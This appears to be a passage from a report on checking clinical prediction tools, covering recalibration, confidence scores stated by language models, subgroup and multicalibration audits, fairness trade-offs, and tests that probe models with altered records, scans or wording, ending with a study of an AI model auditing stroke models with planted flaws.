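Logistic recalibration keeps the patients in the same order as long as *b* is positive, so the AUROC in the sepsis example is 0.71 both before and after the correction. Isotonic regression can change the AUROC slightly because it can give the same risk to patients who had different scores. In *Calibrated and explainable multiparametric MRI radiomics for differentiating tumor positive disease*, the AUROC of a brain-scan model stayed at 0.887 under Platt scaling but fell to 0.871 under isotonic regression.

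Because recalibration keeps the scores in the same order, a hospital that uses the tool only to trigger one alert could get the same benefit by moving the threshold. Suppose it wants an alert whenever the true risk is at least 15%. A 15% threshold on the uncorrected scores flags the 1,400 patients in the top two groups, of whom 180 have sepsis. By the net-benefit formula, with *p* = 15%, the net benefit is −35 true positives, which is worse than having no alert. After recalibration, the same threshold flags only the top 200 patients, of whom 57 have sepsis, and the net benefit is +32. Raising the threshold on the uncorrected scores to 32% would flag the same 200 patients.

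Recalibration matters more when clinicians act on the percentage or when a guideline sets the level of risk that calls for treatment. Van Calster and colleagues compare two British models that predict the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. Their AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. A doctor following the guideline can't change the threshold to compensate for the overestimate.

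### Two models that moved between hospitals

Kawasaki disease inflames the blood vessels of young children and can leave dangerous bulges, or aneurysms, in the heart's arteries. Zhang, Li and colleagues (*Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, 2026) built a model to predict the larger aneurysms. They developed it at a hospital in Suzhou, where 2.4% of patients had these aneurysms, and tested it at one in Fuzhou, where 9.7% did. The model predicted nearly five times as many cases in Fuzhou as there were.

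The error in Fuzhou probably came mainly from the training data. Because aneurysms were rare, Zhang and colleagues had resampled the records until 49% of the training examples had one, and without correction the model overestimated the number of cases in Suzhou about 18-fold. They attribute the error in Fuzhou to the different rates of aneurysm, but that difference should have made the model predict too few cases.

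Changing the intercept to fit Fuzhou made the predicted total match the observed one. This match was guaranteed because the researchers fitted and checked the correction on the same 443 children. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted risk and the outcome (counted as 0 or 1), improved from 0.241 to 0.089, but giving every child in Fuzhou the same risk of 9.7% would have scored slightly better, at 0.088. The AUROC stayed at 0.689, and the model still overestimated risks above 20%.

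The slope in Fuzhou was about 0.7, which suggests correcting the slope too. But with only 43 cases, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.35 to 1.09, so the true slope could have been 1. A local correction, though imprecise, was still much better than one fitted elsewhere. The model's uncorrected risks averaged about 42% in Suzhou and 46% in Fuzhou, so its predictions barely reflected whatever made aneurysms four times as common in Fuzhou. A correction fitted in Suzhou would have left Fuzhou's predictions at less than a third of the true rate.

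Calibration can also fail when the outcome is equally common at both hospitals. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts which thyroid cancers will resist treatment with radioactive iodine. About 15% resisted it at each of two hospitals, and the AUROC was 0.90 at the first and 0.89 at the second. Among patients held back for testing at the first hospital, the average predicted risk was 7.3% and the observed rate was 15.6%. At the second hospital, the average predicted risk was 24.1% and the observed rate was 14.8%. Recalibration would therefore have to raise the predicted risks at the first hospital and lower them at the second.

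The slope at the second hospital was only 0.304. The 43 patients in the highest-risk group had an average predicted risk of 68%, but 16 of them (37%) had resistant cancers. The 13 patients in the middle group had an average predicted risk of 0.3%, but 2 of them (15%) had resistant cancers. Correcting only the intercept would have lowered the middle group's predicted risk, which was already too low. Tan and colleagues recommend recalibration but didn't carry it out. Applying their reported intercept and slope would change a predicted risk of 68% to about 35% and one of 0.3% to about 7%. These figures are rough because the hospital had only 18 resistant cancers, and it would have to check them on new patients.

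### The confidence that language models state

Users can ask a language-model assistant to rate its confidence in an answer from 0 to 100. If clinicians then mark enough answers right or wrong, the hospital can recalibrate these ratings as it would a sepsis score. Researchers usually measure calibration by the expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

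*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil et al., 2026) tested eight models that answer questions about medical images. All eight were overconfident, larger models were no better calibrated, and no way of wording the request helped consistently. For the three mid-sized models, Platt scaling cut the average error of the stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on questions with fixed answers and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open ones. However, the size of the remaining error depends on how the answers are grouped to measure it. With equal numbers of answers in each group, it was about 0.1 for both kinds of question.

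A popular alternative, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds by a single number, which can bring an overconfident 95% down towards 50% but never below it. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) proves that temperature scaling can't calibrate a model that always states more than 50% confidence and is right less than half the time. On school science questions, temperature scaling reduced one small model's error from 0.687 to 0.262, while Platt scaling, which can also shift the log-odds, reduced it to 0.030.

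Low calibration error doesn't mean that the confidence is useful. In *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction*, Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues (2026) asked MedGemma, a medical model, to identify the tissue in 10,004 microscope images. It was right 40.6% of the time and stated the same confidence for 96% of the images. Platt scaling reduced its calibration error from 0.553 to 0.010 by giving practically every answer a confidence of about 41%. This matches the model's overall accuracy but doesn't help a pathologist decide which answers to check. The AUROC of the confidence was 0.499, meaning it distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

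Improving the ranking requires new information about each answer. Gemma-3, MedGemma's general-purpose relative, stated more varied confidences under the same prompt, with an AUROC of 0.70. A differently structured prompt also drew more useful confidences from MedGemma. Sinhal and colleagues also asked MedGemma five versions of each question, and the share of answers that agreed predicted accuracy better than its stated confidence did. Byun and colleagues combined stated confidence with a measure of how slight changes to the image affected the answers. This raised the AUROC by an average of 5.3 percentage points across their models and ways of measuring confidence, but required 20 extra answers per question. If the maker reveals the probability the model assigned to its answer, that probability may be a better starting point. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence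 in Answering Medical Questions* found it better calibrated than stated confidence.

Even after recalibration, a model's confidence may not justify letting it answer unsupervised. Shen tested 22 combinations of small models and sets of general-knowledge questions, looking for a confidence level above which the error rate was at most 20%, with 95% certainty. Only three combinations had such a level, and none had one for a 10% limit. Each test used only 200 questions to set the level, so some models may have failed for lack of data.

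### Errors that cancel out

A correction fitted to all cases together can be right on average but wrong for some kinds of case. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, asked six commercial models 100 questions in each of 20 medical specialties. The average calibration error ranged from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. Chance accounts for some of the error in every specialty, since the measure can't fall below zero and 100 questions is a small sample. But a single correction for all 20 specialties would probably leave the models too confident about social and preventive medicine.

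The same thing can happen with the sepsis scores. Suppose that 200 of the 1,200 patients with a predicted risk of 20% are on dialysis, and 43 of them develop sepsis, compared with 80 of the other 1,000. The original 20% was nearly right for the dialysis patients, whose observed risk is 21.5%. Recalibration lowers it to about 10%, which matches the average for all 1,200 but is less than half the observed risk for dialysis patients. With the alert threshold at 15%, these patients would have set off an alert before recalibration but not after it. The calibration curve for all admissions would look almost perfect, so the hospital would discover the problem only by drawing a separate curve for dialysis patients.

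## Finding and repairing errors in particular groups of patients

Overall sensitivity, like an overall calibration curve, can hide poor performance in one group of patients. In the invented hospital, the alert caught 60% of septic patients and missed 160, of whom 40 were on dialysis. If 60 dialysis patients had sepsis in all, the alert caught only 33% of them, compared with 65% of the other septic patients.

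A subgroup audit measures a tool's errors separately for defined groups of patients. The hospital can start with groups that staff can name, then try combinations of attributes, and finally use an algorithm to find groups nobody has thought of.

### Named groups and how many patients they need

Age, sex, race, language, ward and diagnoses such as kidney failure are obvious places to start, but many of these groups contain few patients with the condition. The 95% margin of error for a measured sensitivity is roughly

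margin = 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*)

where *s* is the sensitivity and *n* is the number of patients in the group who have the condition. Estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 points takes about 246 cases. If 4% of admissions develop sepsis, the hospital needs 6,150 admissions to find them. If the group makes up 5% of patients, it needs 123,000, which is more than twelve years of admissions at 10,000 a year. Accepting a margin of 10 points reduces this to 62 cases and 31,000 admissions.

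Large failures show up sooner. With 60 cases, the dialysis patients' 33% has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it is clearly worse than 65%. Smaller differences are harder to judge. *Same Hospital, Different Outcome* describes a model of deaths among 487 stroke patients in northern Israel. The model predicted 25.4 deaths among Jewish patients, of whom 31 died, and 15.6 among Arab patients, of whom 10 died. Either discrepancy alone could be due to chance. Comparing the two groups directly gave only weak evidence that the model performed differently for them (p = 0.048).

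Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an audit on simulated patients with 16 diseases. Error rates differed between age groups by 11 percentage points on average, but the difference was not statistically significant for any disease. The smallest age group had about 30 patients with the disease, too few to reliably detect a gap of less than 33 points. Roy and colleagues therefore report the smallest detectable gap beside each result.

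A hospital can get more cases by pooling several years or sites, but this may mix patients for whom the tool behaves differently. *Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021) instead used a statistical model to estimate performance, and got more accurate and less variable estimates for small groups. These estimates depend on the statistical model's assumptions, so they are better for deciding which groups to investigate than for declaring a group safe.

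### A score that predicted the wrong thing accurately

Even an audit with plenty of patients will miss a failure if it compares the predictions with the wrong outcome. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial score that health systems use to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more primary care appointments. The health system they studied automatically marked patients who scored above the 97th percentile for enrolment, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

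The score predicted the cost of each patient's care in the coming year, without using race as an input. It was about equally accurate for Black and White patients, so an audit comparing it with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues also found that, at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of conditions, so a model that predicted costs accurately had to understate Black patients' illness. To explain the lower costs,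 Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, and to distrust and discrimination.

A simulation of the effect on access to the programme replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if enrolment had been random among patients with similar scores, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

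Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models in the same way on different targets. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
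| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The maker repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it kept the same inputs and training process but changed the target to a combination of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This figure measures how well the scores reflect illness, not whether more patients got help or did better.

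A hospital could find this fault without seeing inside the model, because the comparison needs only the scores, the patients' races and their health records. Explaining the fault required knowing that the model predicted cost, and changing what it predicted required the maker's help.

### Combinations of attributes

An audit that uses the right outcome can still miss a failing group if it checks one attribute at a time. Suppose a tool predicts a 10% risk for each of 4,000 patients. The table shows how many of them have the event.

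| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 50 of 1,000 | 150 of 1,000 | 200 of 2,000 |
| 65 and over | 150 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 | 200 of 2,000 |
| Total | 200 of 2,000 | 200 of 2,000 | 400 of 4,000 |

Older women have a risk of 15% and older men a risk of 5%, so the tool is wrong by five points for everyone. Yet it appears perfectly calibrated for women, for men and for each age group. Researchers call this problem "fairness gerrymandering".

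A hospital could check the model for every combination of age and sex, but adding more attributes soon leaves too few patients in each group. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 combinations, so 10,000 admissions would average about ten patients and fewer than one case of sepsis per combination.

### Letting an algorithm find the groups

Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, propose grouping patients who are similar in the ways that matter for the outcome. Their audit needs the patients' features, the tool's predictions and the outcomes, but no access to the model. It works as follows:

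1. Randomly divide the records into a discovery sample and an audit sample. If they come from many hospitals, keep each hospital's patients together.
2. On the discovery sample, train a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees, to predict the outcome. Two patients count as similar if many trees sort them into the same final branch. Link each patient to about 30 of the most similar others, and use an algorithm to divide the resulting network into groups, which Modenesi and colleagues call pockets. Make a second set of pockets with a simpler method that gives more weight to features with a strong linear relationship to the outcome.
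3. Freeze the rules for assigning patients to pockets, then apply them to the audit sample. In the forest-based set, leave out patients who don't clearly resemble any pocket.
4. Set aside pockets that are too small to judge. Each needs at least 100 patients in the audit sample, with at least 10 expected to have the event and 10 expected not to. When the data come from many hospitals, each pocket also needs patients from at least 15 of them, and no hospital may supply more than 20%. Report the pockets that fail as untested.
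5. In each remaining pocket, subtract the observed rate from the average prediction. To compare two groups, such as Black and White patients, calculate this error for each of them within the same pocket.
6. Put joint confidence intervals around the results, wide enough to keep the chance of any false alarm across all the pockets to about 5%. With ordinary 95% intervals, 20 independent pockets would give a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

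The separate samples matter because chance errors that make a group look bad in one are unlikely to recur in the other.

Modenesi and colleagues planted errors in simulated data to test whether the audit could find them. When the error affected only one demographic group, the audit located it better than the strongest alternative grouping in 15 of 17 scenarios. When a smaller error affected everyone with certain features, the audit beat every alternative in 12 of 15 scenarios, including cases where opposite errors cancelled out overall. With larger errors, it did better in only 8 of the 15 and worse in 6.

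Most of the losses were to a method that grouped patients by the tool's own errors. That method did better, for example, when the error followed a feature unrelated to the outcome. A file-format fault like the one in the kidney network would be such an error if it affected only some of a hospital's images, because the format is unrelated to whether a child needs surgery. A hospital that suspects technical faults should therefore also group patients by the tool's errors, again using a separate sample. False alarms stayed close to 5% for independent patients but reached 9.1% in a simulation with 150 hospital-like clusters, so data from many hospitals need a stricter test.

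The audit's most useful medical example is APACHE IVa, a score that intensive care units use to predict deaths in hospital. Modenesi and colleagues tested it on 20,923 stays in 40 hospitals.

| Patients | Predicted deaths | Observed deaths | Difference in points, with joint interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11.0% | 8.1% | +2.9 (0.9 to 4.8) |
| Mostly on ventilators | 21.2% | 16.9% | +4.3 (0.03 to 8.5) |
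| Moderate risk | 5.7% | 5.4% | +0.2 (−1.7 to 2.2) |
| Low risk | 5.4% | 2.4% | +3.0 (1.9 to 4.2) |

The moderate-risk and low-risk pockets had almost the same average prediction but very different death rates. Both would be hard to correct with ordinary recalibration, which uses only the score. For instance, cutting every prediction by about a quarter would correct the total, but the adjusted predictions would still average 4.0% in the low-risk pocket, where 2.4% of patients died, and only 4.2% in the moderate-risk pocket, where 5.4% died.

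These results are exploratory because Modenesi and colleagues added this analysis after they had used the audit sample. The low-risk finding held under a stricter test that allowed for similarities within hospitals, but the finding for ventilated patients did not. The researchers couldn't assess a fourth pocket, of neurological patients, because one hospital supplied more than 20% of them. They also couldn't compare Hispanic with White patients, because the Hispanic patients were concentrated in too few hospitals.

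Two chest X-ray classifiers that detect fluid around the lung had similar errors. Neither had a detectable overall error, but both underestimated the risk by 23 to 28 points in a group containing 3% of the images. Both also overestimated it by 5 to 8 points in a group made up mostly of front-to-back films, the view portable machines usually take.

Comparing groups within a pocket can also show a hospital whether correcting the pocket for everyone would close the gap between them. Using synthetic records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, Modenesi and colleagues converted the care-management score into a prediction of the number of chronic conditions. The average error was almost zero, but the score predicted 0.78 too few conditions in a pocket of sicker patients with high blood pressure. That pocket held 49% of the Black patients' records and 33% of the White patients'. Correcting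 it for everyone would therefore help Black patients more often, but it wouldn't close the gap, because within the pocket the score understated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than White patients'.

### Recalibrating several groups at once

The simplest repair is to recalibrate the model separately for each group whose risk it misestimates. In the earlier example, ordinary recalibration assigned a risk of about 10% to 1,200 patients, 200 of whom were on dialysis. Separate corrections would assign 21.5% to the dialysis patients and 8% to the others, matching the rate observed in each group.

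Separate corrections become awkward when groups overlap. A 70-year-old woman on dialysis belongs to at least three groups, each of which may need a different correction. Multicalibration adjusts the predictions until they are approximately right for all the chosen groups:

1. List the groups, which may overlap, and divide the predicted risks into bands, such as 0–10% and 10–20%.
2. Choose a tolerance, such as one percentage point, and a minimum size.
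3. For each group within each band, compare the average prediction with the observed rate.
4. If they differ by more than the tolerance in any set above the minimum size, shift the predictions of everyone in that set by the difference.
5. Check all the sets again, since the shift may have upset another group, and repeat until none exceeds the tolerance.

The process has to end, because every shift lowers the total squared error by at least some fixed amount, and squared error can't fall below zero. Shifting a set's predictions by its average error *d* lowers the set's average squared error by *d*². For the dialysis patients, *d* is 0.115, so the reduction is about 0.013.

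Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, applied multicalibration to models that predict which emergency patients will be admitted to two Boston hospitals. At the adult hospital, the average calibration error across combinations of race and gender was 0.083 before correction. Correcting race and gender as separate attributes reduced it to 0.074, and correcting their combinations reduced it to 0.065. At the children's hospital, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.086 with separate correction and to 0.080 with combined correction. AUROC hardly changed at either hospital.

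The remaining errors are much larger than the tolerance of one percentage point, probably in part because the minimum group size was only 0.1% of the sample, or about 80 visits in the half of the adult data available for fitting. If 30% of those patients were admitted, the observed rate would have a margin of error of about 10 points. An algorithm that keeps adjusting predictions until a group that small is within one point will mostly be fitting noise.

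In a much larger study, *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, Barda, Yona and colleagues adapted the method for two established scores, one for heart disease and stroke and one for bone fractures. The study had more than a million patients for each score and a higher minimum group size, 5,000, according to *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*. The groups were combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. Both scores were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for many groups. The correction reduced the variance of the groups' average errors by 98.8% for the heart score and 94.3% for the fracture score. It was tested on new patients from the same population, so the result doesn't show that it would work elsewhere.

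In *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025) tested a related method, multiaccuracy, on patients who differed from those used to develop the models. Multiaccuracy corrects each group's average error without requiring accuracy in every band of risk. Averaged over two experiments, it reduced the groups' mean calibration error by 71.8%, so the improvement held despite some changes in the population.

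Multicalibration can also use published rates when a hospital has few outcomes of its own. In *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model*, researchers had no individual records of deaths, so they adjusted a baseline model to match reported death rates by age and sex. They had planned to do the same for patients with particular illnesses, but did not because they doubted the quality of the published data.

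### Inferring the cause of a disparity

*Against reflexive recalibration* warns against recalibrating a model without considering why its predictions are wrong. In one of its examples, a heart-disease model underestimated risk among Indigenous Australians, and researchers recalibrated it for them without discussing why. Such recalibration can fail to fix the problem. Recalibrating the care-management score against cost for Black patients, for example, would have changed very little, because its cost predictions for them were already about right.

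However, the cause of a group's errors can be hard to infer from a model's behaviour. Using simulated data, Roy and colleagues tried to tell whether the errors arose because the model relied on misleading stand-ins for group membership or because the group's recorded outcomes were often wrong. They replaced the suspected stand-ins with values typical of another group to see how much the predictions changed, and measured how often predictions and recorded outcomes disagreed.

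The test's diagnosis was correct in all 144 controlled cases. Roy and colleagues then gave the test the wrong input columns in 48 cases where the model relied on stand-ins. It found no material disparity in 36 cases and attributed the disparity to the recorded outcomes in the other 12. Nothing in the results indicated that the test had examined the wrong columns. When both causes were present, it identified only the stand-ins in 21 cases and only the recorded outcomes in 27.

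A real hospital would have even more trouble, because the test compared each group with a simulated version of the same patients without the disparity, which no hospital has. It also required being able to send altered records to the model. Its results are best treated as leads to investigate, and finding no disparity means little without a list of the inputs examined and the reason for choosing them.

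### When fixing one measure worsens another

Hospitals also have to decide what it means for a tool to treat groups equally. It could mean that the tool is well calibrated in each group, or that it has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate in each. When the condition is more common in one group, an imperfect tool can't meet both requirements. The next table shows two groups of 1,000 patients. Every predicted risk is exactly right, and the alert threshold is 10%.

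| | Patients at 2% risk | Patients at 20% risk | Cases | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 500 | 500 | 110 | 91% | 45% |
| Younger | 900 | 100 | 38 | 53% | 8% |

The tool misses nearly half the cases among younger patients because most younger patients have a low risk, and some of them still fall ill. A lower threshold for this group would catch these cases, but it would trigger alerts for younger patients at 2% risk and not for older patients at the same risk.

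In Roy and colleagues' simulations, recalibrating each insurance group separately improved calibration in 33 of 48 runs but narrowed the gap in error rates in only 19. Adding separate alert thresholds narrowed the gap in all 48, from 0.51 to 0.22 on average. The hospital must choose the measure that fits the decision. For a sepsis alert, Roy and colleagues prioritize equal rates of missed cases across groups without an increase in alarms. They prioritize calibration for a predicted risk of death that doctors discuss with families, because the number itself affects the decision.

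Errors can also move from one group to another. *Fairness Theatre* demonstrates this most clearly, although the study isn't medical. It tested six methods of adjusting the outputs of a model that predicts whether students at an Ontario college will complete their programmes. The researchers used their own replica because they couldn't run the methods on the vendor's model. Students predicted to fail go on an adviser's list for help, so a struggling student predicted to succeed is a missed case. The table gives results for three methods intended to treat domestic and international students more equally.

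| Method | Struggling students missed: domestic | Struggling students missed: international | Successful students flagged: domestic | Successful students flagged: international |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 44% | 56% | 8% | 2% |
| Reverse uncertain predictions | 38% | 58% | 12% | 2% |
| Correct apparent bias with a second model | 44% | 77% | 8% | 1% |
| Predict success equally often in both groups | 16% | 9% | 37% | 50% |

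Reversing uncertain predictions and correcting them with a second model both went wrong because, as the researchers implemented them, both methods treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students. The second model changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and left more of those who were struggling undetected. Predicting success at the same rate for both groups missed far fewer struggling students, but only by flagging about half of all students, when advisers had time for at most a quarter.

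Another method made the model almost equally good at recognising successful men and women by predicting success for nearly everyone. As a result, the share of struggling students it missed rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men. On a dashboard that showed only the gap in recognition between successful men and women, this change would have looked like an improvement.

The test data also included 42 students whose gender was unknown. Reversing uncertain predictions raised the share of successful students recognised in this group from 67% to 72%. The rates imply that this was one more student out of 18, and that the same change caused the model to miss three more of the 24 who were struggling.

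## Testing the model by sending it chosen inputs

The patients in a subgroup audit differ in many ways at once. If those with a high lactate level, a sign of severe illness, get oddly low sepsis scores, the cause could be the lactate, their ages or the ward they came from. A hospital with query access can have the model score one patient's record twice, changing only the lactate level, so any difference in the score comes from the lactate. Unlike a subgroup audit, this test doesn't require waiting for patients' outcomes, and it can cover kinds of patient the hospital has never admitted.

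Four faults are fairly easy to look for in this way.

| Fault | What to change | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction of effect | Make one finding worse | The predicted risk falls |
| Abrupt step | Move one value through its range in small increments | The risk jumps at a point with no medical meaning |
| Ignored input | Move an important value from normal to critical | The risk hardly changes |
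| Sensitivity to irrelevant detail | Change something that shouldn't matter, such as an image's file format | The output changes |

These tests compare the model's outputs with one another, so a model could pass them all and still predict twice the true risk for everyone.

### Rules for patient records

Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. They may not know the right output for either input, but they know how the two outputs should be related. Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, propose rules of this kind for clinical models. For a finding that should raise the risk, the rule is

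*f*(*x*′) ≥ *f*(*x*) − 0.01

where *x* is the patient's record, *x*′ is the same record with the finding made worse, and *f* is the predicted risk. The 0.01 is a tolerance for trivial differences. For a detail that shouldn't matter, the two predictions must differ by less than 0.05.

Wu and colleagues tried five rules on three heart-disease models, using 61 test patients. The models had AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.90. Yet raising a patient's value for ST depression, an abnormality on the heart tracing that often indicates poor blood supply, lowered the predicted risk in 77% to 87% of patients. The outcome labels may have been reversed, because 139 of the 303 patients (46%) in the original Cleveland data had heart disease, but Wu and colleagues count 54.5% as having it. If they were, the models had learned to predict health, and their AUROCs looked good because the test patients' labels were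 reversed too. A direction test can catch this mistake, which comparing predictions with the recorded outcomes would miss.

The rules can also be wrong. One of the five required the prediction to stay the same when the patient's sex changed, although men and women of the same age differ in their risk of heart disease. In the stroke data that Liu and Yang used, patients with either low or high blood pressure did worse, so a correct model would fail a rule that higher pressure must never lower the risk. Wu and colleagues plan to have intensive care doctors review rules and to revise or drop any with less than 80% agreement, but they hadn't done this for the pilot.

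Inputs that a model ignores are hard to find in ordinary test data because few of the patients are extremely ill. Pias, Afrose and colleagues, in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (2025), constructed test cases with critical or rapidly worsening vital signs and ran them through models that predict death in hospital. The models failed to recognise 66% of the injuries in these cases.

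A direction test can also expose a fault in a tool that already affects care. Since 2018, Britain has used the Transplant Benefit Score to match patients with donated livers. Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, reported that adding cancer to a patient's record could raise the patient's predicted survival. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, then tested the part of the score that predicts survival without a transplant, using 1,000 simulated patients who didn't have cancer. Adding cancer raised predicted survival for 99.9% of patients under 39, 12% of those aged 40 to 59 and 74% of those over 60. Patients predicted to survive longer without a transplant appear to need one less, so the fault could move cancer patients down the list. The fault can occur because the score uses separate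 formulas for patients with and without cancer. Those formulas are public, but the test needed only the predictions.

### Altered and generated scans

Image models other than Covid-19 detectors also rely on cues unrelated to disease. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists several that researchers have found, including the manufacturer of an MRI scanner, surgeons' pen marks on skin, and chest drains. Heatmaps can suggest which cues a model might be using. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, they often highlighted the markers that label the patient's left or right side, which differed in style between the images with and without Covid-19. Changing only the suspected mark in an image is a stronger test of whether the model relies on it.

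Such a test can also rule out a suspected cause. *DDxBasis* (2026) examined a chest X-ray classifier that seemed to do slightly better when a film's rotation matched the usual pattern of disease than when it went against it, with a gap in AUROC of 0.046. Rotated films have black corners, which the classifier might have been using. Filling the corners with the shade of the film's border reduced the black area from 4.6% to 0.2% of the image, but the gap stayed about the same, at 0.051, so a hospital would have gained nothing by cropping the corners off every film.

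The same classifier relied much more on whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back or back to front, with a gap of 0.225. A grey patch can't change the beam's direction, so Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, used an image generator to redraw a patient's X-ray as if the beam had gone the other way. They trained ten classifiers to detect fluid around the lung, with an increasingly strong artificial link between the beam's direction and the fluid. Redrawing the X-rays changed 11% of predictions when there was no link and 47% when the link was strongest. The AUROC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so it was of little use for detecting this reliance on direction.

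When a generator redraws an image to change the view, it may also change the disease shown. In one of Xing and colleagues' checks, a separate classifier found the same fluid status as in the original in only 73% of the redrawn images. Some of the changed predictions may therefore have been correct, so a hospital should compare its result with the 11% for an unbiased model rather than with zero.

The same problem affects generators that add disease. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) added a single disease to normal chest X-rays, and all four models tested also changed their predictions for other diseases. Two radiologists judged 93% of the edited images realistic, though the test included no real images for comparison. But the generator often enlarged the heart too, in 35% to 50% of images for most of the diseases requested and in 92% of those meant to show fluid in the lungs.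 A model that predicted an enlarged heart in these images may have been right. A radiologist can look for such side effects before the hospital blames the model, but may miss subtle changes that still affect the model's output.

Some models read an image together with a written report and may largely ignore the image. *ModaLens* (2026) replaced the image with one in which the finding in question had changed, according to a separate classifier. The models changed their answers only 7% of the time with the original report, but 37% of the time with no report. Relying on a radiologist's report may be sensible, but a hospital couldn't use such a model to catch the radiologist's mistakes.

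### The same case in different words

For a language model, the usual test is to rewrite a case without changing its medical content. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) swapped or removed the patient's gender, or made the description more emotional or more hesitant. They asked five models whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. GPT-4o matched the majority view of three doctors 91.7% of the time on the original cases, but its accuracy fell by 10.1 points when the description was more emotional.

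Some of that drop may be legitimate, because rewriting can alter the case. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) warns that rewriting may hide or downplay clinical information. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore had doctors judge the rewritten cases too, with no doctor seeing two versions of the same case. On the cases where the doctors' majority view hadn't changed, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points and the other models lost between 1.3 and 14.2. The doctors gained 0.8 points, but selecting those cases almost guaranteed that their score would be stable.

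All five models are well behind current models, so a hospital would have to repeat the test on the assistant it uses. It should also send each version several times, because a language model may give different answers to the same question. Gourabathina and colleagues asked three times and took the majority answer.

### A blinded test with planted flaws

A hospital has to choose which of thousands of possible queries to send, and it could leave that choice to a language model. Liu and Yang tested how well this works in their November 2026 study of hidden stroke models, planting flaws in the models to see whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could find them.

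They used records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries in the 1990s. They trained four kinds of model (logistic regression, an additive model called an explainable boosting machine, gradient-boosted decision trees and a neural network) to predict death within six months, and the same four to predict death or dependency. They then made three copies of each of the eight models and planted a different kind of flaw in each copy:

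- An underestimated group. The copy subtracted 1.0 from the log-odds of patients who met two or three conditions, such as women who had lost half their field of vision. This turns a 20% risk into about 8%.
- A reversed effect. Drowsiness, for example, lowered the predicted risk instead of raising it.
- An abrupt step. The copy added or subtracted 1.0 above an arbitrary point, such as a systolic blood pressure of 159. Adding 1.0 turns a 20% risk into about 40%.

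Astra audited each of the 24 flawed copies and eight clean models three times. It could run calculations and query the model, but it saw only the model's predictions. It was asked to look for problems of these three kinds but wasn't told that any had been planted. A typical audit took 16 minutes.

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the result amounts to 23 successes on 24 models, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%.

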